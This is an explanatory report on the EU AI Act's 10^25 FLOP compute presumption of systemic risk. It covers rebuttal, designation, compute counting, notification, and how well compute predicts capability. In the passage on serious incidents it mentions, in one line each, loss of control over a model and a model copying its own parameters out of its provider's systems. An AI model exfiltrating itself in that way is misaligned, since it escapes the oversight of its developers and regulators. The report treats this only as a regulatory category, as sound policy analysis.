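# Rebutting and overriding the EU AI Act's compute presumption of systemic risk

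## The rule and the terms it uses

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, the Union's executive arm, proposed it in 2021 to regulate AI systems, meaning finished products, according to the risk they pose. During the negotiations, the Council and the European Parliament added a chapter on the models those products are built on, such as OpenAI's GPT series, Google's Gemini and the models of the French company Mistral. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note on the law's timetable, summarises the Act as grading systems by risk and models by capability.

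That added chapter, Chapter V, has two tiers. All providers of general-purpose AI models have a basic set of duties, mostly documentation. Providers of the most capable models, officially "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", have further duties of testing and security. The Act presumes that a model is highly capable if training it took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), the elementary arithmetic steps of a computer, until its provider shows otherwise. A provider may argue that its model is an exception (rebuttal), and the Commission may move a model below the threshold into the upper tier (designation). Both procedures exist because a compute figure can overstate or understate a model's capability.

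### The definitions

*Article 3*, a page of the European Commission's online edition of the Act, defines general-purpose AI models and their providers. A general-purpose AI model "displays significant generality", performs a wide range of distinct tasks competently, and can become part of many other systems or applications. The definition excludes models that are still in research, development or prototyping and have not reached the market. The provider is whoever develops the model, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the Union market under its own name or trademark. This applies whether or not users pay, and whatever the provider's home country.

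A company cannot tell from this whether its own model qualifies, so the Commission supplied a figure. Its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) normally count a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. That is roughly the compute needed to train a model with one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) on a large body of data. The figure is only an indication. A speech-transcription model trained with 10^24 FLOP exceeds it but is not general-purpose, because it does only one thing well. The presumption of systemic risk starts a hundred times higher, at 10^25 FLOP. That threshold also has a higher legal rank, because the legislators wrote it into Article 51, whereas 10^23 appears only in the Commission's guidance.

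The concept that separates the classes is high-impact capabilities. Under Article 3(64), a model has them if its abilities "match or exceed" those "recorded" for "the most advanced" models of its kind. The definition specifies no required task or score. The standard is relative to the leading models, so it rises whenever a stronger one appears. The European Commission accepts this consequence in its guidelines and declines to tie the term to any fixed level. A model that was among the most advanced in 2024 might therefore no longer qualify in 2026, even if it has not changed. The word "recorded" presupposes that someone has tested the leading models and kept the results. Article 3 leaves open how far a model may trail the leader and still match "the most advanced" models, in the plural.

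The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Systemic risk is narrower (Article 3(65)). It must be specific to high-impact capabilities and have a significant impact on the Union market, either through the models' reach or through actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the model to the products other companies build on it. The European Commission's *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) lists loss of control over a model as one example, along with risks to safety and fundamental rights.

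The definition limits systemic risk to risk that is specific to high-impact capabilities, so a model without those capabilities cannot pose it, however many people use the model. A provider can therefore contest its classification by arguing about capability alone. This reading fits poorly with Article 51, which also allows the Commission to classify a model for having an *impact* equivalent to that of the most capable models.

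Article 51(2) measures training compute as the "cumulative amount of computation" used for training, in floating-point operations. Article 3(67) defines such an operation as any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers, the usual computer format for numbers with a fractional part. What counts toward the total is harder to define, and the guidelines devote an annex to it. The European Commission likes the measure because it combines a model's size and the amount of its training data in one figure, typically proportional to their product, that a developer can estimate fairly easily. But the Commission also concedes that compute is "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". The legislators had set a higher standard in a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles, where they wrote that thresholds for high-impact capabilities should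 be "strong predictors" of generality, capability and systemic risk (reproduced in the unofficial edition at artificialintelligenceact.eu).

### Ways into the upper class and out of it

The European Commission's *Article 51* contains the classification rule as it stood on 27 July 2026. A model is classified as posing systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, judged with suitable technical tools such as indicators and benchmarks (standard tests that yield a score), or if the Commission has decided that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The compute presumption relates to the first condition, where the compute figure is evidence of high-impact capabilities and the capabilities themselves are the legal test.

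In practice, the capability condition depends almost entirely on the compute threshold. Article 51(3) directs the Commission to adjust the threshold and add benchmarks and indicators when the state of the art makes this necessary. It would do so by delegated act, a legal act by which the Commission amends specified parts of a law. In July 2026 the article still contained only the figure of 10^25. Unless a delegated act adds to it, the Commission recognises only two triggers for the duty to notify: crossing that figure, or using a large enough amount of further compute to modify a model that already has high-impact capabilities. The Commission's *General FAQ* calls the capability condition the "compute threshold condition".

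Suppose a provider used 8 × 10^24 FLOP to train a model that matched the leading models. Under the literal wording of Articles 51 and 52, the model would be classified as having systemic risk, and the provider would have to report it. Under the Commission's reading, the provider would not have to report it, and the Commission would have to notice the model and designate it.

A model can enter the class by three routes, and the European Commission's *Article 52* contains the procedure for each. Under the compute presumption, a provider whose model meets the compute threshold, or will meet it, must notify the Commission within two weeks. If the provider fails to notify and the Commission learns of the model anyway, the Commission may designate it under Article 52(1). Under Article 52(4), the Commission may designate a model on the criteria of Annex XIII, which include size, benchmark results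 and reach. It may do so on its own initiative or after a qualified alert, a formal warning from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts.

How a provider can contest a model's systemic-risk classification depends on how the model was classified. A provider that notifies the Commission may file a rebuttal with its notification, arguing that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. If the Commission rejects the arguments, the model stays in the systemic-risk class. A provider whose model the Commission designated under the Annex XIII criteria may request a reassessment, at the earliest six months after the decision and only for reasons that have arisen since. Article 52 offers reassessment only to providers of designated models, so a provider whose rebuttal is rejected cannot request one under that article.

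The Commission must also publish a list of the models in the class and keep it up to date, with due regard for trade secrets. A model's classification is therefore public in principle, even when the evidence for it is confidential.

### What classification adds

The European Commission's *Article 53* sets out the basic duties. Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation ready for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. Providers from outside the Union must also appoint a representative inside it.

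Article 55 adds four duties for the upper class, which the European Commission sets out in its FAQ:

- Model evaluation, with standardised protocols and up-to-date tools. This includes adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave and document what happens.
- Assessment and mitigation of systemic risks at Union level, whether they stem from the development, the marketing or the use of the model.
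- Tracking of serious incidents, with reports to the AI Office (the part of the Commission that supervises model providers) and, where appropriate, to national authorities, without undue delay.
- Adequate cybersecurity for the model and for the physical infrastructure behind it.

The guidelines give some of these duties a wide scope. The European Commission expects work on systemic risk to continue through a model's whole life, which begins with the large pre-training run, the main run that builds the model's general abilities, before there is a product. Serious incidents include a death, serious damage to health, property or the environment, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental-rights law. The AI Office also counts serious security breaches, such as a model copying its own parameters out of the provider's systems.

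Providers can show that they comply by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document written by independent experts, or by other adequate means, which the Commission assesses. There is no technical standard to follow instead. According to the European Parliament, as of October 2026 the Commission had not asked the European standards bodies to write one for general-purpose models.

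Open-source developers have more to lose from classification than others. If a model is not classified as posing systemic risk, its provider is exempt from three of the basic duties when it releases the model under a free and open-source licence, does not monetise it, and publishes its parameters, architecture and information on its use. Those duties are to prepare documentation for authorities, provide information to downstream companies, and appoint a representative in the Union. Article 53(2) withdraws the first two exemptions once a model poses systemic risk, and Article 54 withdraws the third. A non-EU company that gives away a model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP can therefore gain seven duties, while a closed competitor gains four.

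That holds only for models that qualified as open-source. The European Commission does not accept a licence as open-source if it bars commercial use or requires a separate agreement above a certain number of monthly users, so a model can be free to download and never have had the exemptions.

### The dates

The duties in Chapter V have applied since 2 August 2025, when the European Commission also gained the power to accept or reject rebuttals and designate models. Its enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, as its *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* confirms. It can now demand information, run its own evaluations, require a provider to mitigate risks or recall a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler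 in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The European Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after the large pre-training run as part of the same model's lifecycle. On that reading, a provider that updates a model in 2026 still has until 2027 if the model was first released in early 2025, but a model from a new pre-training run does not get the extension.

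The EU first substantively amended the Act in July 2026, through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amendment postponed the rules for many high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028 but did not change the timetable of the rules for general-purpose models (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

Their substance also survived, at least for classification. The Commission's edition of the consolidated text of 27 July 2026 marks new and amended passages, and there are none in Articles 51 and 52. The amending text at artificialintelligenceact.eu shows that legislators rewrote Article 3's definition of a safety component and added definitions of smaller companies. The definitions of general-purpose model, high-impact capabilities and systemic risk are unchanged.

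### The standing of the guidelines

The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But they set out how the European Commission reads the Act, and the Commission has said it will enforce the Act on that basis, assessing each case on its facts. Providers may act on a different reading, but only the Commission has the power to enforce Chapter V.

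The AI Act itself sets the 10^25 figure, the two-week deadline, the demand for "sufficiently substantiated arguments" and the six-month wait before reassessment. The 10^23 figure is the Commission's interpretation, and so is the view that a model's life starts with its pre-training run. The Commission also interprets the Act to mean that a company modifying someone else's model becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. The Commission can revise these interpretations on its own, and the Court could reject them. The Commission has promised to review its guidelines as technology and markets develop.

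The current guidelines date from 18 July 2025, when the Commission approved the content of a draft under the number C(2025) 5045. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), the official download page, offers them in all 24 official languages and listed no revision in May 2026. A law-firm notice on Mondaq gives the date as 18 July 2026, but the year is more likely an error than a sign of a second edition, since the day and month match the original.

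## How training compute is counted and notified

### From the training plan to the notification

In its guidelines, the European Commission expects a provider to make its first estimate of a model's cumulative training compute before it begins the large pre-training run. The reason, given in recital 112 and reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, is that training on this scale takes considerable planning and developers allocate computing capacity in advance, so they can know before training ends whether a model will cross the threshold.

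If the estimate exceeds 10^25 FLOP, the provider must notify the Commission without delay, and within two weeks at most. Article 52(1) starts the two weeks when the model meets the requirement or when "it becomes known that it will be met". The Commission takes the second phrase to cover any case where the provider can reasonably foresee that the model is likely to cross the threshold, so a notification can be due before training starts. Article 52 does not require the provider to wait for an answer before it starts training.

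If the estimate is below the threshold, the provider must keep tracking its actual and expected compute during the run and for the rest of the model's life. A longer run than planned can push the total over the threshold, and so can heavy post-training (the further training that turns the raw model into a usable product). The two-week notification period then starts when the provider learns that the threshold has been or will be crossed.

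The notification can be short. The European Commission asks for the estimated compute in FLOP, to two significant figures (its example is 2.3 × 10^25), and a description of how the provider estimated it, including any approximations. If the provider has arguments against classification, it submits them with the notification.

The European Commission's FAQ on the Act counts notification among the "straightforward" duties, which the Commission expects providers to comply with without further delay. It was more patient about the complex duties in the first year. Providers that were already training or planning such a model on 2 August 2025, for release after that date, had to notify the Commission by 16 August 2025.

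### Which operations count

For the 10^25 threshold, the European Commission's guidelines generally require providers to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. For models outside the systemic-risk class, "training compute" means only the compute used directly to update the parameters. The Commission considers a complete list of what counts impossible because training methods change too fast, but it gives examples of compute to include and exclude.

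| Compute spent on | Counts toward 10^25? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and any other updates to the model's parameters | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is not publicly accessible, including samples the provider discards | Yes |
| Training earlier models whose parameters the provider merges into the new one or uses as its starting point | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
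| Evaluations and red-teaming | No |
| Research and failed data experiments that only teach the developers something | No |
| Training the parent model in distillation | No |
| Training auxiliary models, such as reward models that score answers | No |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | No |

Some discarded work counts toward training compute. If a developer generates 100 synthetic samples (training examples written by a model) and trains on the best 10, it must count the compute for all 100, because it needed all of them to find the 10. If a data-generation experiment fails and the developer discards all the results, it counts none of that compute. The Commission does not mention abandoned pre-training runs. Under its general rule, such a run should count if its parameters become the starting point for the next attempt, but not if the developer keeps only the lessons from it.

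Distillation trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger "parent" model. The compute used to train the parent does not count toward the smaller model's total, even when the same company owns both. But the European Commission confirms in its FAQ that the compute used to generate those outputs does count, unless the outputs are publicly accessible.

The guidelines do not mention reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many attempts at a task and learns from their scores. The compute used for the resulting parameter updates clearly counts, but the compute used to train a separate reward model does not. Generating the attempts probably counts, since it contributes to the model's capabilities, but providers have to infer this.

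### The two methods of estimation

Providers may use any method. The European Commission describes two in the annex to its guidelines, one based on the hardware and one on the model's architecture. The hardware formula is:

C = N × L × H × U

C is the training compute in FLOP, N the number of chips, L the time they run in seconds, H their theoretical peak speed in FLOP per second, and U the average share of that peak they achieve. If the number of chips changes during training, the provider calculates the compute for each period and adds up the results. All operations count equally, whatever their numerical precision, so a provider cannot lower its total by training at lower precision.

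In one of the Commission's examples, training a language model took 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s. With a peak of 989 × 10^12 FLOP per second per chip and an assumed utilisation of 50%, that is about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. On the same assumptions, 10^25 FLOP takes about 5.6 million chip-hours, or 23 days on 10,000 H100s.

The architecture method counts the operations in the training calculation itself. A neural network learns through forward passes, which compute an output, and backward passes, which compute how to change the parameters. The provider multiplies the number of passes by the operations in each. For large "dense" language models, in which every parameter takes part in processing every piece of text, there is a convenient approximation:

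C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, the words or word fragments that a model reads. The factor of 6 comes from adding about two operations per parameter per token in the forward pass and four in the backward pass.

Take a dense model with 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

This is below the threshold. A dense model with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens is well above it:

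6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

The second result agrees with an estimate by the Austrian regulator RTR for Meta's Llama 3 405B, which the German-language article *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* reports.

The formula gives the number of training tokens as much weight as the parameter count. A dense model trained on 15 trillion tokens crosses the threshold at about 111 billion parameters, but the 70-billion-parameter model would also cross it if trained on 24 trillion tokens. Among the European Commission's own examples, a model with 600 million parameters took more compute (1.3 × 10^23 FLOP) than one with 3.8 billion (7.5 × 10^22 FLOP) because it was trained on eleven times as many tokens. Repeated tokens count each time, so in another example the Commission counts 164 passes over the same 61 billion tokens as 10 trillion tokens.

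In a mixture-of-experts model, only some of the parameters work on each token, so using the total parameter count in 6 × P × D overstates the compute, and the provider must instead count operations per pass. The formula also leaves out the compute used to generate synthetic data, which can take a model over the notification threshold. Suppose the provider of the 70-billion-parameter model uses a 405-billion-parameter parent model to generate 5 trillion tokens and includes the best tenth in the 15 trillion training tokens. Generating text takes only forward passes, so the extra compute is about 2 × (405 × 10^9) × (5 × 10^12), or 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP. The total rises from 6.3 × 10^24 to just over 10^25 FLOP, and the provider must notify.

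If that synthetic data were publicly accessible, the extra compute would not count and the model would be below the threshold again. The Commission makes this exception because a developer may be unable to tell public synthetic data from other public data. The wording covers both text a developer collects from the web, where this reason makes sense, and data a provider generated and published itself, where it makes much less sense.

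### Errors near the threshold

The European Commission accepts an estimate if, in the provider's best judgement, it is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. The margin does not affect the two models above, but it matters a good deal for models between them.

| Dense model | Estimate (FLOP) | Range at ±30% | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 6.3 × 10^24 | 4.4 × 10^24 to 8.2 × 10^24 | Below |
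| 100 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 9.0 × 10^24 | 6.3 × 10^24 to 1.2 × 10^25 | Below on the estimate, possibly above in fact |
| 120 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 1.1 × 10^25 | 7.6 × 10^24 to 1.4 × 10^25 | Above on the estimate, possibly below in fact |
| 405 billion parameters, 15.6 trillion tokens | 3.8 × 10^25 | 2.7 × 10^25 to 4.9 × 10^25 | Above |

If an estimate is between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25, the true value could be on either side of the 10^25 threshold. Under the guidelines, whether the provider must notify depends on the estimate itself, not the top of its range. The provider of the 100-billion model may therefore hold off on notifying, as long as it monitors the run. If the count later reaches 10^25, the provider must notify, however reasonable the first estimate was.

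With the hardware method, most of the uncertainty before a run is in the utilisation figure. A provider that plans for 50% utilisation but achieves 40% over the same hours performs a fifth fewer operations than it estimated, for example 8.0 × 10^24 instead of 1.0 × 10^25. With the architecture method, parameters and tokens are easy to plan, but compute outside the formula, such as for synthetic data and later post-training, is harder to estimate.

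The Commission expects providers to document their assumptions, method and remaining uncertainty. A provider near the threshold has good reason to do this well, because fines under Article 101 require intent or negligence, and a careful record is its best evidence that an error was neither intentional nor negligent.

### Later versions by the same provider

The count is cumulative, and the European Commission treats all versions from one large pre-training run as the same model, including those that others develop on the provider's behalf. If a provider releases a model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and uses another 2.5 × 10^24 on post-training over the following year, the total is 1.05 × 10^25 and the provider must notify the Commission, even if each update was small and had its own product name.

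The European Commission explains the choice in its FAQ. Developers constantly make small changes to models on the market, and they also sell more heavily post-trained versions as "new" models. The Commission found no good way to separate changes that matter from those that don't, and chose a single rule "for now" to provide legal certainty.

Under this rule, outsiders cannot tell from a product name whether a release is legally new, and the Commission concedes that determining this may require non-public details of the training process. The rule is also hard to reconcile with recital 111, which describes cumulative compute as covering activities "prior to deployment", because the Commission tells providers to keep counting after release.

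### Modifications by another company

The European Commission considers a company that modifies another company's model to be the provider of a new model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative criterion is that the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. (This criterion is in paragraph 63 of the guidelines, although some cross-references point to paragraph 60.) Who counts as the modifier depends on the case, and control over the model's parameters may be an important factor when a customer fine-tunes a model through the original provider's online service.

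For the 405-billion-parameter model, a third of the original training compute is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. If the company trains all the parameters further, the parameter count cancels out, and the test is whether it uses more than 5.2 trillion tokens, a third of the original number. The Commission chose a relative threshold because the same amount of additional data takes more compute on a larger model, so a fixed figure would have treated large and small models differently.

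A company may not know the original compute and may have no means of estimating it. The Commission then substitutes a third of the relevant legal or indicative threshold:

- If the original model poses systemic risk, the limit is a third of 10^25, about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.
- Otherwise it is a third of 10^23, about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP.

These substitutes can be far stricter than the rule they replace. A third of the 70-billion model's compute is 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP, 63 times the fallback figure. A company that modifies such a model without knowing its size or training data could become a provider after training on some 80 billion tokens, while a competitor that knows both could train on almost 5 trillion before becoming one. Developers that keep their compute figures secret therefore expose their customers to a legal risk.

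When the original model is in the systemic-risk class and the modification exceeds the limit, the Commission presumes that the new model also has high-impact capabilities. The modifier must notify the Commission and take on the systemic-risk duties. The Commission reasons that the original provider could not reasonably have foreseen how so large a change would affect the risk. For the basic duties, the modifier's documentation, copyright policy and training summary need only cover the modification. Few companies modify models on this scale, and the Commission calls the criterion "primarily forward-looking".

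The two rules leave a gap just below the threshold. Suppose one company trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and another trains it further with 2.4 × 10^24. The total is 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP, which exceeds the Act's threshold. But the second company used only 30% of the original compute, so the one-third criterion does not make it a provider, and the first does not have to count work that another company did on its own account. On the guidelines' figures, neither company would have to notify the Commission. This can happen with any original model between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. The Commission could still act, because the one-third criterion is only indicative and designation remains available, but it would first have to find out about the model.

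### Failure to notify

When the European Commission designates an unreported model under Article 52(1), the systemic-risk duties apply from the moment the model met the condition for classification. When it designates a model under Annex XIII, the duties start only when it informs the provider. A provider that waits a year to report a model that meets the condition may therefore have breached its testing and security duties for most of that year, as well as its duty to notify the Commission.

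On 10,000 H100s at 50% utilisation, the 405-billion-parameter model would take about 89 days to train and would pass 10^25 FLOP on day 24. If its provider had finished the estimate more than two weeks before training began, the notification deadline would have passed before the run started, and the systemic-risk duties would have applied for the last two months of the run.

A provider that does not notify also loses the chance to rebut the presumption, because a rebuttal has to accompany a notification, and it can request reassessment only if its model has been designated under Annex XIII.

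Under *Article 101* of the AI Act, the European Commission can fine a provider only if it finds that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, and it must weigh the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement. Before deciding, it must send the provider its preliminary findings and hear the provider's response. The Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The AI Office would probably contact the provider informally before any of this. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the office has relied mainly on technical dialogues with companies and expects to use its formal powers when dialogue is not enough.

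## How well training compute tracks capability

Training compute is only evidence of capability, so the usefulness of the counting rules depends on how closely the two are linked. The link was strong enough when legislators settled on 10^25 FLOP in late 2023, but it has since weakened. The threshold now covers models that are no longer among the most advanced, and it can miss capable ones.

### Why the legislators chose compute, and 10^25

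*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study by outside experts for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, lists four advantages of compute as a regulatory measure. Capability tends to rise with compute, a pattern that researchers have described in "scaling laws" by comparing models trained with different amounts of it. Developers can estimate compute before training. Outsiders, such as the companies that rent out chips, may be able to check it without seeing trade secrets. Compute is also expensive, so a threshold mostly affects well-funded developers.

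The second advantage is probably decisive for the AI Act. A provider may have to notify the Commission before training starts, when it has a compute budget but no model to test, so a benchmark score could not trigger the duty that early.

Some critics of the threshold accept compute as a measure. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, calls for a much higher threshold. It still prefers compute to the amount of training data, because quality matters more than volume, and to the amount invested, which is even further removed from capability.

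The specific figure of 10^25 is less well justified. Recital 111, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 51 Classification of General-Purpose AI Models*, calls compute "one of the relevant approximations" of capability and asks for an "initial threshold", but it doesn't derive a figure. The European Commission says in its FAQ that 10^25 was meant to capture the most advanced models. At the time, it estimated that training one cost tens of millions of euros, and only a handful of companies did so.

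Estimates by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI training runs, fit that account. OpenAI's GPT-4, the leading model for most of 2023, took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train. Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, announced that December, took about 5.0 × 10^25, and the start-up Inflection reported 1.0 × 10^25 for Inflection-2. When the Council and the Parliament reached their agreement in December 2023, 10^25 was a round number just below the compute used to train the world's best models.

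### Older models above the threshold

The leading models have since far exceeded that number. Epoch AI has identified 33 publicly disclosed models that probably took at least 10^25 FLOP to train, and another 22 that it believes are below the threshold but cannot confidently rule out. It does not count fine-tuned variants separately. The list stops at mid-2025, so the current count must be higher.

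The largest run on the list is xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP. That is about 22 times Epoch's estimate for GPT-4, released less than two years earlier. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 is next at 1.5 × 10^26, a figure Epoch labels speculative, followed by OpenAI's GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25. The smallest is Mistral Large, at 1.1 × 10^25. The compute presumption treats Mistral Large and Grok-3 alike, although Grok-3 took about 42 times as much compute.

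GPT-4 is the clearest example of a model that still exceeds the compute threshold but probably no longer meets the definition of high-impact capabilities. Its training compute is fixed, but OpenAI alone has released several stronger models since 2023.

Epoch AI rates its compute estimates as high-precision for only 9 of the 33 models, and it gives no figure for 8, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Where a developer disclosed too little, Epoch often worked backwards from benchmark scores to the compute that would normally produce them. These estimates can't be evidence that compute predicts capability, because the method assumes it does. When Epoch tried the method on models whose compute it knew, the results were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Claude 3 Opus, which Epoch estimates at 1.6 × 10^25, could therefore easily be below the threshold.

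Forecasts differ in scope, but all show a growing number of models above high compute thresholds. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, expect between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. Epoch counts a model as notable if it is, for example, highly cited, widely used or state of the art. It warns that this leaves out many models when a threshold is far below the compute of the leading models. It knew of at least 324 models above 10^23 FLOP but counted only 156 of them as notable.

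More models do not necessarily mean more regulated companies. The 33 models on Epoch's list came from 12 developers. The independent experts who chaired the drafting of the Code of Practice's security rules had assumed 5 to 15 providers, according to a statement accompanying the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. By the chairs' own measure, the threshold did not yet cover too many companies by mid-2025, though it arguably covered some of the wrong ones. The chairs were worried about the following years, when they expected hundreds of models to qualify.

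### Capable models below the threshold

A model can match larger competitors with less training compute if its developer uses better algorithms, trains it on a stronger model's outputs, or lets it compute for longer when it answers.

Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given level of capability. Researchers disagree widely about how quickly this happens, with estimates from about 3 times to about 60 times less compute per year. The difference matters enormously for a fixed threshold:

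| Yearly efficiency gain | Compute for the same capability after one year | After two years | Time until 10^23 FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^24 | About 4 years |
| 60 times | 1.7 × 10^23 | 2.8 × 10^21 | Less than 14 months |

Both rows start from a model trained with 10^25 FLOP. At the faster rate, after little more than a year, a developer could reproduce that model's abilities using only the amount of compute at which the Commission begins to consider a model general-purpose.

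Such a copy does not therefore belong in the systemic-risk class, because high-impact capabilities are defined relative to the most advanced models. The leading developers use better algorithms too, usually with far more compute, so by the time a small model matches last year's leader, the most advanced models are normally more capable. Efficiency gains create a gap in the rule mainly when one developer finds a method that its competitors lack, or when the leaders stop putting their gains into larger training runs. They also create a gap if the concern is absolute danger, because a dangerous skill remains dangerous when it takes less compute to produce, and Article 3(64) sets no fixed level of skill.

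Distillation more directly transfers capability from a model above the threshold to one below it. Suppose a developer trains a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, which takes 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP. A parent model with 405 billion parameters generates 1 trillion of those tokens, which adds about 8.1 × 10^23 FLOP. The total is 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP, or 15% of the threshold, although training the parent took 3.8 × 10^25. The small model is usually less capable than its parent, but its training compute is still a poor guide to its capability, because most of the compute behind its abilities was used to train the parent.

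The third method uses compute after training. A "reasoning" model writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. Each token takes roughly two operations per parameter, so a model with 70 billion parameters uses about 1.4 × 10^14 FLOP for an answer of 1,000 tokens and 1.4 × 10^16 for one of 100,000. The longer answer may solve a problem that the shorter one does not. The compute used to produce an answer does not count toward the 10^25 FLOP threshold, although the extra training that teaches a model to make good use of a long chain does.

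Erben and colleagues list this among the reasons why the correlation between pre-training compute and capability has weakened. For this reason, Epoch AI did not estimate the compute of reasoning models from their scores. It considers OpenAI's smaller reasoning models, o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini, likely to be below 10^25 FLOP. Under the Code of Practice, signatories with models in the systemic-risk class are to consider the computing resources available when a model is in use as they assess its risks, although the presumption does not count those resources.

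Some direct evidence suggests that the threshold separates models poorly when their compute is close to it. Epoch AI tested its method on held-out models with known training compute, estimating that compute from their scores. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B was trained with 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP but scored like a model trained with 1.5 × 10^25. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 was trained with 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP but scored like one trained with 2.0 × 10^25. Both models were trained with less compute than the threshold but performed like models above it. The method also underestimated compute for the smallest Llama 3, which scored like a model trained with about half its actual compute.

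These are mid-sized models, and their scores do not show that they were among the most advanced. It is less clear whether the threshold has missed a model that was. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* maintained in July 2025 that the 10^25 threshold captured all frontier models at the time. A statement quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons takes the opposite view, that the Chinese company DeepSeek had already shown that developers could reach frontier capabilities with less compute. The disagreement is partly about what counts as a frontier model, since the Act does not say how close to the leading model others must come.

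Ranking two models by training compute can also put them in the wrong order of capability, even when both come from the same company. Epoch researchers concluded that GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released that February, although GPT-5 is the stronger model. This does not put GPT-5 below the present threshold, because GPT-4.5 used more than six times that amount. But a new threshold near the top of the range of compute now in use could cover the weaker model and exclude the stronger one.

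### What Article 51(3) allows

The legislators expected the compute threshold to become outdated. Under Article 51(3), as the European Commission reproduces it, the Commission "shall" update the threshold by delegated act "when necessary". This is a duty, but the Commission judges when an update is necessary, and the article sets no date for a review.

The Act also doesn't specify whether the threshold should rise or fall. It cites algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as examples of relevant developments. More efficient hardware makes large training runs cheaper, so more companies cross a given threshold, which is a reason to raise it. But better algorithms let a smaller run reach the same capability, which looks like a reason to lower it.

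The Act defines high-impact capabilities relative to the most advanced models. If the threshold is meant to identify those models, it should follow the compute used to train them, which has risen. Erben and colleagues recommend using compute to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models rather than to track a fixed level of capability, which efficiency gains make increasingly difficult.

### A higher number, a relative threshold or benchmarks

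The simplest change is to raise the figure to 10^26, as *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act* proposes. An alternative is to define the threshold as a share of the largest training run so far, for example one tenth. The effects on the 25 models for which Epoch AI gives a compute estimate would be very different:

| Threshold | Models caught, of 25 | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
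| 10^25 FLOP | 25, two of them exactly at the line | 103 to 306 by the end of 2028 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2 (Claude Opus 4 and Grok-3) | About 30 notable models by the start of 2027, 235 by 2030 |
| One tenth of the largest run (4.6 × 10^25 FLOP) | 6 | About 11 new notable models a year by 2030 |

A threshold of 10^26 would have been too high in mid-2025. The chairs of the Code's security chapter named o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the most advanced models on the EU market. Of the three, Epoch has a training compute estimate only for Claude Opus 4, with a range that starts at 5 × 10^25. The higher threshold might therefore have left all three outside the presumption.

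The same threshold would be too low in a few years. Epoch AI's median scenario assumes that the compute of the largest training run grows 4.6 times a year, which would offset a tenfold increase in the threshold in about 18 months. Even in Epoch's conservative scenario, in which investment stalls, 61 notable models exceed 10^26 FLOP by 2030, compared with 528 in its aggressive scenario.

A relative threshold would not need repeated amendment, and the number of models it covers should grow slowly. In a typical year since 2010, about three notable models have used more than a tenth of the largest run's compute. The median projection for 2030 is 11 such models, although the scenarios range from 3 to 56.

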